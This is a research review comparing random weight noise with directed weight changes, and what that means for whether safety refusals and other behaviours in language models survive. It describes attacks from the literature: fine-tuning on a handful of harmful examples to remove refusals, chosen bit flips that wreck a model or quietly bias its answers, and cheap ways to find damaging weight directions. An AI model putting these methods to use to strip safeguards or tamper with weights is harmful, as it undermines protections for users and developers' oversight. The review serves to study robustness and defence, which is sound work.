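# Random weight noise and directed weight updates: what a trained model's behaviour survives

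## What counts as a random or a directed change to a model's weights?

A neural network computes its outputs from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training to improve those outputs. A large language model has billions of them. After training, a memory chip may corrupt a few weights, an engineer may round them all to save space, or someone may train the model further. The distance the weights move is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues added random noise to every weight of four open chat models, and up to a certain amount of noise the models still refused harmful requests. But in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues largely removed such refusals by fine-tuning finished models (training them a little further) on as few as ten harmful examples.

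A disposition is a stable tendency of a trained model to behave in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests. How well dispositions survive changes to the weights matters to companies that publish a model's weights and want its safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them. It also matters to developers who find a fault in a model and want to remove it with further training.

### Loss, curvature and flatness

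Training lowers a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For example, suppose a network has only two weights and multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the desired output for an input of 1 is 1. A suitable loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. Training steps the opposite way. At w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 1 the gradient is (0.2, 0.24), so a training step lowers both weights. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero, so how the loss changes nearby depends on its curvature. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature in each of its principal directions. Here the eigenvalues are 2, in the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0, in the direction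 that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss to about 0.011 in the first direction and about 0.00001 in the second.

The Hessian depends on the correct answers used in the loss. The related Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities, regardless of the correct answer. If the output of the two-weight network is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, its Fisher matrix at (1, 1) happens to equal the Hessian. Raising both weights changes the output, but raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount hardly changes it.

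A loss is flat around some setting of the weights if it rises little when the weights move a short distance, and sharp if it rises a lot. That leaves open which direction the weights move in. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, give formal definitions of two answers. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise in loss under random noise of a given size. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that any weight change of a given size can cause. In their simplest form, close to a minimum, the two come to:

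- average case: ½ρ² × the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, where ρ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight;
- worst case: ½ρ² × the largest eigenvalue, where ρ is the length of the whole step.

The average and worst-case changes in loss differ even more away from a minimum. The slope of the loss cancels out of the average, since noise is as likely to point downhill as uphill, but it dominates the worst case. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for a common class of networks, measured flatness also depends on how the weights are parameterised. In the two-weight network, setting w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves every output unchanged but raises the largest curvature from 2 to about 100.

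### How the change comes to be chosen

Two weight changes of equal length can have very different histories, and the history is what this classification goes by.

A random perturbation is a change to the weights chosen without regard to its effect. Examples include hardware faults that corrupt arbitrary bits of memory and Gaussian noise that a researcher adds on purpose. Peng and colleagues drew a random direction, rescaled it layer by layer to match the size of each layer's weights, and moved the model's weights along it in small steps. At each step, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model fulfilled.

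Other changes are incidental, meaning they have a purpose unrelated to the disposition. Rounding weights to fewer bits is one example. The rounding errors are not random, since each follows from the value of the weight, but nobody picks them for their effect on refusals. Fine-tuning on unrelated data carries more risk, because it follows the gradient of some objective and may disturb the disposition as a side effect. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-following datasets weaken refusals, though less than harmful examples do. The amount of harm seems to depend on the data. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took the weight changes from several fine-tuning runs on one model and rescaled them to the length of a random perturbation. Safety held up about as well along the direction of a run on data similar to the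 original training data as it did along a random direction. Along the direction of a run on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset less similar to the original data, the model stayed safe over a shorter distance.

A directed update is a change chosen for its effect on the model's behaviour, usually by following a gradient. Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

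Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the present weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions in the i-th example, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the answer the trainer wants. In words, it is a search for the change that makes the wanted answers most probable. An attacker who strips out a safeguard and a developer who corrects a fault can use the same formula with different answers. The examples need not look like the behaviour they produce, either: one of the sets that Qi and colleagues wrote contained ten examples with no toxic content, only drills in obedience, and it broke the refusals as well. Editing a few hand-picked weights is also a directed update. At the far end lies a search that Chen and colleagues ran, which used gradients to find the direction of a fixed length that damages a model most.

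Random variation followed by selection is harder to place. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, work this way. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models by making 30 copies in each round, adding different Gaussian noise to every copy, and scoring the copies on a task. They then moved the original model by

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how far that copy's score lay above or below the average (in standard deviations), N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The method computes no gradient at all. It still raised the accuracy of a three-billion-weight model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 10.0% to 60.5%.

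Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the method can improve the parent model even when every noisy copy scores worse than the parent, as happened for long stretches of training. They explain this by splitting each noise vector into a part along the gradient of the reward and a part at right angles to it. Copies whose noise points up the gradient lose less than the others and so count for more in the update. When the noise vectors are summed, the useful parts add up, while the rest partly cancel. In the simplest version of their model, where the reward changes linearly with the weights, the update has an expected length of α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1)/N) across it, where d is the number of weights and N the number of copies. For seven billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways part is roughly 15,000 times as long as the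 useful part. Nearly all of the update is therefore harmless noise, and the small remainder changes the model's behaviour.

Selection can steer a model even when the perturbations aren't summed. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a procedure that samples random perturbations of a large pretrained model, keeps the few that do best on a task and combines their answers by vote. This is competitive with standard methods of further training. For the question of what a disposition survives, random variation plus selection therefore belongs with directed updates, because the task scores determine which perturbations are kept.

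### Where the hope of robustness comes from

Biology gives one reason to expect robust traits to last. Selection usually favours the organism that copies itself fastest, but when mutations are common it can favour a slower one whose offspring survive them more often. Suppose that every offspring carries a mutation, and that a tenth of strain A's mutants survive, compared with a fifth of strain B's. Strain B then outgrows strain A even if A copies itself one and a half times as fast. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, use this kind of arithmetic to explain an experiment with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. Forty strains evolved for 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in mutation rate. The experimenters then took the twelve pairs with the largest differences in copying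 speed and had the two strains in each pair compete. In each pair, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50% faster. It won when mutations were rare but died out when they were common. The effect is called "survival of the flattest" because the slower winners were on lower but flatter fitness peaks, where a typical mutation does little harm.

Machine learning supplies the other. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, and many researchers think the resulting noise drives training out of sharp minima and into flat ones. The idea that flat minima mark simple networks that do well on new data dates from the 1990s. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) did much to make it popular. They trained six image and speech networks with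 small and with large batches, then searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. The large-batch solutions, which had less noise in training, were roughly 10 to 100 times sharper and mostly did worse on new data. Later work suggests the link between flatness and performance is much weaker. Andriushchenko and colleagues found little correlation in modern networks, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports that common techniques for improving a network often lead to both sharper minima and better performance.

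Evolution strategies combine the biological and computational versions. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that these methods maximise the average score of many noisy copies of a network, so they favour regions of weight space where noise does little harm. Networks trained this way to control a simulated walking robot tolerated weight noise much better than equally skilled networks trained with a standard reinforcement learning method.

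### The inference and its weak joint

One can argue from these findings that a model's dispositions would survive fine-tuning. Noisy training tends to leave a network in a flat region, where moderate changes to the weights don't alter its behaviour. A disposition learned there would be robust to such changes, and fine-tuning is one of them. If this argument holds, fine-tuning would preserve both the safeguards people rely on and the faults they need to correct.

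The argument uses "robust" in two different senses. In the premise it means that a typical change of a given size does little, which is a claim about the average case. The conclusion requires the disposition to withstand a change chosen to remove it, which is much closer to the worst case. The evidence for the premise doesn't support this stronger claim. In the experiment with digital organisms, both environments rewarded fast copying, and nothing selected against the traits of the flat strains. Keskar and colleagues noticed that even around their sharp minima, the loss climbs steeply in only a small share of directions, perhaps 5%. An optimiser can concentrate its changes in those few directions, whereas random noise is spread over all directions.

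Flatness also depends on the loss, and retraining introduces a new one. Suppose the two-weight network at (1, 1) is retrained to output 0 instead of 1. The old loss has zero gradient at that point, but the new loss, ½(w₁w₂)², has gradient (1, 1), which lies along the steep direction of the old loss. Training therefore moves the weights straight along that line, and not in the direction in which the old loss was flat.

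Some researchers make the inference more carefully. Peng and colleagues claim only that refusals survive as long as fine-tuning stays inside the region where random noise leaves them intact, which they call the safety basin. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers every possible weight change, including hostile ones. If a model keeps an average safety score of p (on a scale from 0 to 1) under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then after any weight change of length r its average score under the same noise is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

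This guarantee is real, but it covers only tiny changes. For one model of about seven billion weights, Chen and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. Noise of that size on every weight adds up to a step about 250 units long. With p = 0.9, however, the guaranteed score falls below one half once a chosen change exceeds about 0.004 units. The bound is a minimum, and a real fine-tuning run may do far less damage than it allows, so experiments are needed to find out what happens to a disposition between those two lengths.

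## Why does a directed change do more than random noise of the same size?

A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that changes the loss fastest, while random noise of the same size is spread across all directions. Simple geometry gives the size of the difference in their effect on the loss.

### Slope

A short step of length r from the current weights changes a loss by about r‖g‖ cos φ, where g is the gradient of the loss at those weights, ‖g‖ is its length, and φ is the angle between the step and the gradient. For a step straight up the gradient, cos φ is 1.

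If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the cosine between a random step and the gradient is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d.

With a billion weights, only about 0.00003 of a random step's length typically lies along the gradient, so the step has to be about 32,000 times as long as a gradient step to change the loss by the same amount. The gap grows over a training run. A hundred gradient steps in roughly the same direction move the weights a hundred step lengths, while a hundred random steps move them only about ten because their directions are unrelated.

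Evolution strategies, which train a model by averaging many noisy copies, show the same gap between directed and random changes. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares them with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that follows a gradient. The two performed about equally well on the new task, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 1,000 times as far in the same number of steps, as one would expect if most of each update is random movement. However, the models trained with evolution strategies gradually lost an earlier skill. The paper attributes this loss to the size and density of the updates, although it tracked only one earlier task.

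### Curvature

Random movement can do damage even where the loss has no slope. Write λᵢ for the eigenvalues of the Hessian H at a minimum, and uᵢ for the component of the step's direction along the i-th eigenvector. A short step of length r then costs

½r² Σ λᵢuᵢ².

In a random direction, each uᵢ² again averages 1/d, so a random step of length r raises the loss by r² tr(H)/(2d) on average, where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) shows this result. The worst step of the same length raises the loss by r² λmax/2, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue.

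The worst step therefore raises the loss λmax divided by the average eigenvalue times as much as a random one. This factor would be 1 if the loss curved equally in every direction.

Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and one millionth in all the others. The ten sharp directions contribute 1,000 to the sum of the curvatures, and the rest add about another 1,000. A random step of length 1 raises the loss on average by 2,000 divided by two billion, or one millionth. The worst step of length 1 raises it by 50, which is 50 million times as much.

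An update can do harm without pointing in the worst direction. Suppose 1% of its squared length lies in the ten sharp directions. That part raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the other 99% adds less than a millionth. This update is at about 84 degrees to the sharp directions, yet it raises the loss 500,000 times as much as a random step of the same length. Random noise would need a length of about 700 to do equal damage, assuming the formula still holds that far from the minimum.

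A developer who tests a model with random noise will practically never come across such an update. On average, a random step has a hundred-millionth of its squared length in the ten sharp directions. A lemma in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) limits how far random directions stray from this average. In this example, it implies that the chance of that share reaching 1% is below one in 10^2,000,000.

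In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that the same average holds for the loss of a disposition, with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. They use this as a baseline for fine-tuning on an unrelated task, which would almost never damage refusals if it moved the weights in a random direction. They argue that real fine-tuning doesn't fit this baseline. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

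### What a measure of sharpness leaves out

Besides average-case and worst-case sharpness, Wen and colleagues define ascent-direction sharpness, the rise in loss after a step along the gradient. In the example with ten sharp directions, the three measures are as follows.

| Measure | Direction of the step | Cost of a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-direction | random, averaged over all directions | 0.000001 |
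| Ascent-direction | along the gradient at the present weights | from 0.0000005 to 50 |
| Worst-direction | whichever raises the loss most | 50 |

The middle row covers a wide range because the gradient is zero at the minimum, so how much a step raises the loss depends on where near the minimum it begins. If the weights are slightly off the minimum in one of the flat directions, the gradient points along that direction, and following it raises the loss even less than a random step does. Near a minimum, the gradient's component in each direction is the displacement in that direction multiplied by the curvature. The sharp directions have 100 million times the curvature of the others, so after a small random displacement almost all of the gradient lies in them, and a step along it raises the loss by nearly 50.

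Even when the gradient of a model's loss is zero, an attacker who wants to raise the loss can find the directions in which it curves most sharply by moving the weights a tiny distance at random and then computing the gradient once. The attacker doesn't need to compute the Hessian or search a billion directions.

Average-case sharpness limits the worst case only loosely. At a minimum, no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum. The worst step can therefore raise the loss by at most d times as much as the average step of the same size, where d is the number of weights. Here d is a billion, so if a random step raises the loss by one millionth on average, the worst step could raise it by up to 1,000.

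### The gradient of a different loss

Retraining usually lowers a new loss instead of raising the old one, so it can move the weights even where the old loss has zero gradient. Whether the old disposition survives depends on how much of that movement is in directions where the old loss rises sharply.

If a model is trained to give different answers to the same prompts, much of the weight change is likely to be along directions that strongly affect its outputs. Suppose the new loss is half the squared difference between the model's outputs f and the new targets y, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The gradient is then Jᵀ(f − y). If the outputs are the means of normal distributions with variance 1, the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ, and the gradient's component along a Fisher eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is √λ times the matching component of the error f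 − y. The gradient therefore has little component along directions that hardly affect the outputs.

Suppose the error is the same size in every direction. With the eigenvalues from the example above, half of the gradient's squared length would then lie in the ten sharp directions. A step of length 1 along the gradient would raise the loss on the old disposition by about 25, half as much as the worst possible step. Although the new training doesn't look for the worst direction, it has to change outputs that the old disposition controls, and these outputs are most sensitive to weight changes in the sharp directions.

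Data on an unrelated subject may produce a gradient that starts at right angles to the sharp directions, but Springer and colleagues show why it might not stay that way. Training recomputes the gradient at every step, and the curvature of the new loss can turn it towards the sharp directions. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the old loss is 50a², which is sharp in a and flat in b. Near the starting point (0, 0), let the new loss be −b − ab. Its gradient there is (0, −1), so training at first changes only b, and the old loss stays at zero. Once b is positive, the gradient also has a component in a. After a training time t (the number of steps multiplied by their size), a has grown to about ½t² and the old loss to about 12.5t⁴. The old loss is about 0.001 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.8 at t = 0.5.

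The general theorem has the same form. Springer and colleagues assume that the disposition depends on a few sharp directions, that the new gradient starts nearly at right angles to them, and that the curvature of the new loss bends the training path towards them. Under these assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. A defence that removes the sharp directions only from the first gradient would not prevent this damage, because later gradients differ from the first.

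The damage that Springer and colleagues describe as inevitable is inevitable only if the third assumption holds. They did not measure the bending in a language model, because the calculation requires too much computation at that scale. They also assume that the original model matches the desired behaviour exactly, although they say that weaker conditions would be enough. The theorem explains how unrelated training could break a disposition after a period of apparent safety, but not how often this happens.

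### The same geometry in a model's inputs

Researchers found this gap earlier in image classifiers. A classifier may keep the same label when heavy random noise covers a picture, yet change it after a carefully chosen alteration too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues worked out that if the smallest alteration that changes the label has length r, a random alteration needs a length of about √d × r to change it, where d is the number of values that make up the image.

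They also studied cases in between, in which an attacker may choose any alteration within a random subset of m dimensions. The required length is then about √(d/m) × r. In the simple case of a classifier with a flat boundary between two labels, the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it. An attacker confined to m random dimensions can't follow that route exactly. Even in the best available direction, only about √(m/d) of the distance moved is towards the boundary, so the attacker must move about √(d/m) times as far. With 1% of the dimensions, the alteration needs to be only about ten times the minimum length, so confining an attacker to a random subset gives little protection if the attacker can search within it.

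Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured lengths were within about 10% of the prediction, even when the attacker could use only a hundredth of the dimensions.

If the formula also held for weights, a search through a million random directions in a model with seven billion weights would need a step about 84 times the minimum length, compared with 84,000 times for a single random direction. But Fawzi and colleagues did not test weights, and their proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat, increasingly so as m/d shrinks. For a single random direction among billions, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be billions of times the distance to the boundary. The figures for weights are therefore an extrapolation, although the tenfold result for 1% of the dimensions requires much less flatness.

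### A guarantee based on noise

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that provides the best argument for expecting a model that tolerates random weight changes to resist chosen ones too. The bound relies on randomised smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect image classifiers against altered inputs. Here, it averages the safety scores of all the models that can be produced by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the original model's weights. Fine-tuning moves the centre of this distribution of models by some distance D. If D is much smaller than σ, the distributions before and after fine-tuning overlap almost completely, so their average safety scores must be nearly equal.

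The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates safe models, which score 1, from unsafe models, which score 0, and the weights move straight towards the boundary. Along this direction, the cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If its centre starts at a distance a from the boundary, the average score is p = Φ(a/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a = σΦ⁻¹(p). After a move of length D, the remaining distance is a − D and the average score is Φ((a − D)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ). No other arrangement with the same starting score gives a lower result, so the average score after any move of length D is at least this high.

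The floor falls to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at D = σΦ⁻¹(p). For Qwen2.5-7B, the seven-billion-weight chat model, this distance is about 0.004 (0.003 × 1.28). The noise is about 251 units long, some 65,000 times that distance. The ratio is √d divided by Φ⁻¹(p), so it contains the same factor of √d that separates random steps from gradient steps. Despite its length, the noise moves the weights by only about 0.003 in any one direction, so the test supports conclusions only about chosen moves up to roughly that length.

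A higher score under noise would hardly change this. Even if all 100,000 of Chen and colleagues' noisy samples had been safe, their statistical method would have certified a score of about 0.99995, and the distance at which the floor reaches one half would have risen only to about 0.012. The value of σ is also uncertain, because their paper gives 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in an appendix. With the larger figure and p = 0.9, the distance would be about 0.04.

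### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues also measured how far several kinds of further training moved the same model. The table compares these distances with 0.004, the distance at which the guaranteed score reaches one half, and with the length of the noise.

| Change | Distance | Multiple of guaranteed distance | Share of noise length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the chat model to its official long-context version | 152.06 | about 40,000 | 61% |
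| From the base model to the chat model | 25.98 | about 6,800 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | about 820 | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 | about 65 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 | about 18 | 0.03% |

Every distance is beyond the range the guarantee covers, even with the larger value of σ. The run on harmful examples has the shortest distance, and refusals collapse quickly as the weights move in that run's direction.

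*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports small relative weight changes from fine-tuning, about 0.1% after reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, and about 0.9% after supervised fine-tuning. But if a 0.1% change fit within a distance of 0.004, the model's full weight vector would be only a few units long, and noise of length 251 would be far longer than the weight vector itself.

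Chen and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. Because common fine-tuning runs are shorter than the noise that the model tolerates, they infer that these runs stay within the region where its abilities survive. The base model is a counterexample. It is only 26 units from the chat model, so the training that taught the model to act as a chat assistant was a directed update about a tenth as long as the noise. Reversing that update would undo whatever the training had added. Chen and colleagues didn't test base models, which they excluded for being unable to hold a conversation. Many models within 251 units of the chat model, the length of the noise, have lost its dispositions, but random noise almost never lands on them.

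For the guarantee to cover a move of 26 units with p = 0.9, the model would have to tolerate noise with a standard deviation of about 20 on every weight, almost 7,000 times the level Chen and colleagues used. Covering the run on harmful examples would take about 18 times their level, which is less far-fetched but still a large increase.

Small networks have come closer. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used the method to protect a watermark, a hidden behaviour that lets owners recognise a stolen network. They trained an image classifier to give planted labels to certain marked images, adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to its weights during this training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they guaranteed 51% accuracy on the marked images after any weight change of length 1. Fine-tuning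 at a low learning rate moved the weights 2.85 units in its first pass through the data, so it left the guaranteed region after about a third of a pass. At a learning rate ten times higher, the first pass moved them almost 20 units.

A real attack could change the weights by as much as that guarantee covers, but providing the guarantee lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 86.0%. Training became unstable when Bansal and colleagues raised the noise to 1.5 with the same settings. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which develops watermarks for image generators, argues that such methods suit small classifiers and don't transfer directly to large diffusion models.

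### A guarantee for the average of many noisy models

Even if the bound covered longer distances, it would still apply only to the average score of noisy copies, so a developer who wants its protection has to add fresh noise whenever the model is used. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the noise out. The fine-tuned model without noise may then behave badly even though most of its noisy copies behave well.

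In the watermark experiment, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the protected CIFAR-10 network for 50 passes at the low learning rate. Its noisy copies still had a median accuracy of 100% on the marked images, but the network itself, which is what a thief would use, scored only 9.4%, about chance for ten classes. A watermark trained without noise did slightly better, at 17.2%. Other attacks gave different results. When the attacker trained the network on labels from the original network, the noise-trained watermark kept 81% accuracy without added noise, compared with 30% for the ordinary one. When the attacker also used regularisation and a much higher learning rate, even the noisy copies lost the watermark.

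Ordinary fine-tuning improves a model on the fine-tuning data, but nothing in the procedure protects what the model learned before. This weakens Chen and colleagues' second argument, which doesn't depend on the bound. They reason that because fine-tuning aims to improve a model, it should do less harm than random noise, so the damage from noise should serve as a practical upper limit.

In their own measurements on a small language model with 127 million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 on each weight, a total distance of about 56 units, raised the loss on the original training text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on web text, mathematics or code moved the weights only about 0.56 units but raised that loss to between 3.39 and 3.59. The fine-tuning steps were about a hundredth as long as the noise and increased the loss roughly 17 to 27 times as much, although none of the three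 datasets was chosen to harm the model.

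## How do networks respond to random bit errors and to chosen bit flips?

Gaussian noise changes every weight slightly, whereas memory faults change only a few weights, sometimes by a large amount. Chip designers study random faults because they want to run networks on cheap, unreliable memory, while security researchers study what happens when someone chooses which bits to flip. Their results allow a direct comparison of random and directed changes to the same stored numbers.

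### How much one flipped bit changes a weight

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and some bits affect the weight's value much more than others. Many networks in everyday use store their weights as eight-bit integers. Each layer has a step size, and every weight in it is a whole number of steps. The lowest seven bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 steps, and the top bit stands for −128. With a step of 0.001, a weight of 0.005 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.004, but flipping the top bit changes it to −0.123. If all eight bits are equally likely to flip, the top one accounts for three quarters of the expected squared change in the weight.

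The jumps can be far larger in floating-point formats, where some bits form an exponent that sets a power of two. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, give the example of a weight of 0.5 in a 16-bit format. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 0.500488, flipping the sign bit to −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit to 32,768.

A single random bit error can ruin a floating-point network if it hits the wrong bit. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that ResNet-18, an image classifier, stopped working after they flipped the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight. Storing weights as integers limits how much a flip can change them, and most research on tolerating bit errors uses integer weights.

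### Random errors in low-voltage memory

Chips use less energy at lower voltages, but below a certain voltage some memory cells start to fail. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) set out to train networks that tolerate these failures. In their error model, each bit of each weight flips independently with probability p. The faulty cells in a given piece of memory stay the same from one use to the next, and lowering the voltage further adds new ones. Accepting an error rate of 1% saves about 30% of the memory's energy. Common error-correcting codes can't correct all the errors at this rate, because 13.5% of 64-bit words have at least two errors and the codes can't fix more than one per word.

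The main experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs and a network with 5.5 million weights. At eight bits per weight, an error rate of 1% flips about 440,000 bits. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, reports how three protections affect the share of test images the network gets wrong. Each row of the table adds a protection to those above it.

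| Protection | No bit errors | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantisation | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| Weight clipping, layer by layer | 5.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| Training with random errors at p = 1% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

With all three protections, 440,000 random errors lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, even though they were a large disturbance. The signal-to-noise ratio that Stutz and colleagues give for a network with the improved quantisation implies that errors at this rate form a vector about 8% longer than the weight vector itself.

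Quantisation is the conversion of weights to integers. The improved version rounds each weight to the nearest step instead of always rounding down, and it fits the range of integers more closely to the weights in each layer. These details hardly affect accuracy when there are no bit errors, but at p = 0.5% they cut the network's error from 24.8% with a standard scheme to 11.3%. With a single range for the whole network, even p = 0.05% raised the error to 86%. Accuracy without bit errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a network tolerates faults.

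Weight clipping keeps every weight below a fixed size during training. Bit errors shrink along with the weights, so their relative size doesn't fall. Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping helps by making the network spread its decisions over more weights. Training rewards confident answers, which need large differences between the network's outputs, and a network with small weights can produce these only by using many of them. To test this explanation, they changed the training targets so that the network no longer had to be so confident. As they had predicted, the clipped network's error rate at p = 1% rose, from 13.1% to 29.4%.

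The third protection flips random bits in the weights at each training step. It computes one gradient with the original weights and one with the corrupted weights, then uses both to update the original weights. The errors must be different each time. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of errors at p = 2.5%, it misclassified 7.4% of images under that pattern but 61.6% under new random patterns at the same rate. Networks trained with fresh errors also performed well under error patterns measured on real chips, including one whose faults ran along columns of the memory. But training with errors in the weights didn't help with errors in the input images.

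### Chosen flips in image classifiers

Rakin and colleagues flipped selected bits in an eight-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. To help choose the bits, they used the gradient to estimate how much each flip would raise the loss. Flipping 13 of the network's 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. Reducing ResNet-50, a larger network with 204 million bits, to random guessing took only 11 chosen flips.

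A rough comparison suggests that the choice of bits mattered much more than how far the flips moved the weights. The squared change in a weight averages about 2,731 squared steps for a random flip and is 16,384 for a flip of the top bit. If the step size were the same in every layer, 100 random flips would move the weights about 13% further than 13 flips of top bits, yet the chosen flips did more damage. The comparison is rough because step sizes differ between layers.

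### One flip in a language model

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers, but their accuracy can still depend on a single weight. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, stored in a 16-bit format. The models initially scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and one chosen bit flip in each model reduced its score to zero. The new value of the weight had to stay within the range of the other weights in its layer, so the damage didn't depend on an abnormally large number. The scores come from 100 questions and the best of three runs, but the drop is far too large to be a sampling error.

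Most of these models had many such bits. Guo and colleagues tried 100 candidate bits in Llama-3.1-8B on this exam, and flipping any one of 52 of them pushed accuracy below the level of guessing. When they excluded the part of the model that contained most of these bits, they found 18 more elsewhere. Models with eight-bit weights were somewhat more resistant. In three of 14 tests on these models, no single bit flip in an eight-bit weight was enough.

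A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better search may succeed. One attack that flipped only sign bits left the language model Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy on a sentiment test after 500 flips, and its results suggested that language models tolerate chosen flips fairly well. Guo and colleagues later reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip.

The effect of a single flip also varies between models. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to select 64 bits per method in each of three language models, then flipped them one at a time. With one method, 62 of the 64 bits in Mistral-7B each reduced the model's accuracy by at least half when flipped. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method found no bit that reduced accuracy by a tenth or more, while Rakin and colleagues' older method found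 five.

Some flips changed a model's behaviour without much effect on its score. In Llama-2-7B, 18 of the bit flips chosen by the older method each made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of 1,140 exam questions. At least 14 of these flips reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in a test of general ability.

Wang and colleagues also flipped the same bits in models that combine these language models with image recognition. Many of these positions were still sensitive, although the combined models' weights may differ from those of the originals. In three models built on Llama-2-7B, all 64 bits from one method reduced accuracy on questions about images by at least half when flipped.

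### When random errors are catastrophic

Random errors sometimes destroy a language model too. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped each bit in the main weight matrices of OPT-125M, a small language model, with a probability of 0.03%. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The undamaged model has a perplexity of about 25. After the flips, perplexity stayed close to that in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

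Larger models failed less often in 1,000 trials at the same error rate. Perplexity rose above 100 in 0.1% of trials for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, and in 0.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception at 3.4%, so size alone doesn't prevent these failures.

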